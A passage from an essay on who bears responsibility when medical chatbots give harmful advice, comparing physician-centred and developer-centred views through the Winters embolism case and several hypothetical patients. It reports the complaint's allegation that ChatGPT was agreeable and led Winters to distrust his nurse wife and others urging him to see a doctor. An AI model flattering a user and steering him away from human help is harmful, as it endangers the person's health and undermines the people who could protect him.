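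Patients may also not mention the chatbot to their clinicians. Suppose Jane had never used a hospital app but had asked a chatbot at home, which told her that sterilisation fails less than 1% of the time. Her surgeon would see no transcript but would still have to make sure she understood the material risks. Asking Jane to estimate the ten-year risk herself would reveal the mistake, whatever its source. The surgeon's existing duty therefore covers much of the problem for patients about to have treatment.

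A doctor has less responsibility to correct a patient's false beliefs when the doctor is not proposing treatment. A patient who comes in about a sore knee may not mention her dizzy spells because a chatbot led her to believe they were harmless. Xie and colleagues suggest that clinics ask about AI advice before the visit. A short question would help, like the ones doctors ask about herbal remedies, but it would be unreasonable to blame a doctor for failing to correct a belief that the patient never mentioned.

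Doctors should also take care not to favour patients who use these tools. Xie and colleagues worry that someone who arrives with a detailed AI summary will receive more attention than an equally sick patient who cannot afford a smartwatch. They want clinics to prioritise patients by medical need and to offer everyone standard symptom forms and help from staff.

### What the two positions imply

The view that the treating physician stays responsible is of little help to Winters. He told his hospital doctors about ChatGPT only after the embolism, when they could no longer prevent it. They are responsible for how they treated him in hospital, but not for what ChatGPT told him in June.

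A supporter of that view could go further and argue that if a machine cannot be responsible and patients need someone who is, perhaps no company should offer individual medical advice without a physician. Winters's demand that ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment comes close to this, and g-AMIE similarly withholds individual advice until a physician approves it. But according to the complaint, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT for medical advice each week. Giving each person one minute of a clinician's time would take about 3.8 million hours, or the full working week of some 96,000 clinicians. In practice, the rule would leave most of these people with no individual answer, including those who have no doctor to ask.

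The view that developers and health organisations should be held responsible fits Winters's case better. OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would remember, how agreeable it would be and which requests it would refuse. No hospital chose the system or trained anyone to use it, so OpenAI has no organisation it could share the responsibility with.

OpenAI could still argue that Winters shares responsibility. His wife is a registered nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor. An American jury could reduce his damages for ignoring them. His lawyers reply that ChatGPT taught him to discount that advice. If the messages they quote are typical of the conversations, that reply is strong, because a company cannot fairly rely on a user's family as a safeguard while its product encourages him to distrust them.

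Under the physician-centred view, the system could renew the woman's lisinopril only if a doctor was able to stop the prescription. Under the developer-centred view, the system could renew it alone, but the company would be responsible for the renewal, along with any public body that approved inadequate rules.

The two views are closest when a patient brings a chatbot's advice to an appointment. Suppose the patient with kidney disease takes the painkillers for two months, then tells a doctor, who does nothing, and the patient continues for another two months. The company that made the chatbot should answer for the first two months. The doctor should answer for failing to stop the harm after that, or the clinic should if it left no time to ask about medicines. The company does not escape responsibility for the later months merely because a doctor missed its mistake. Medical evidence may not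 show how much of the kidney damage happened before the appointment, so a court might have to divide the compensation by a rough estimate.
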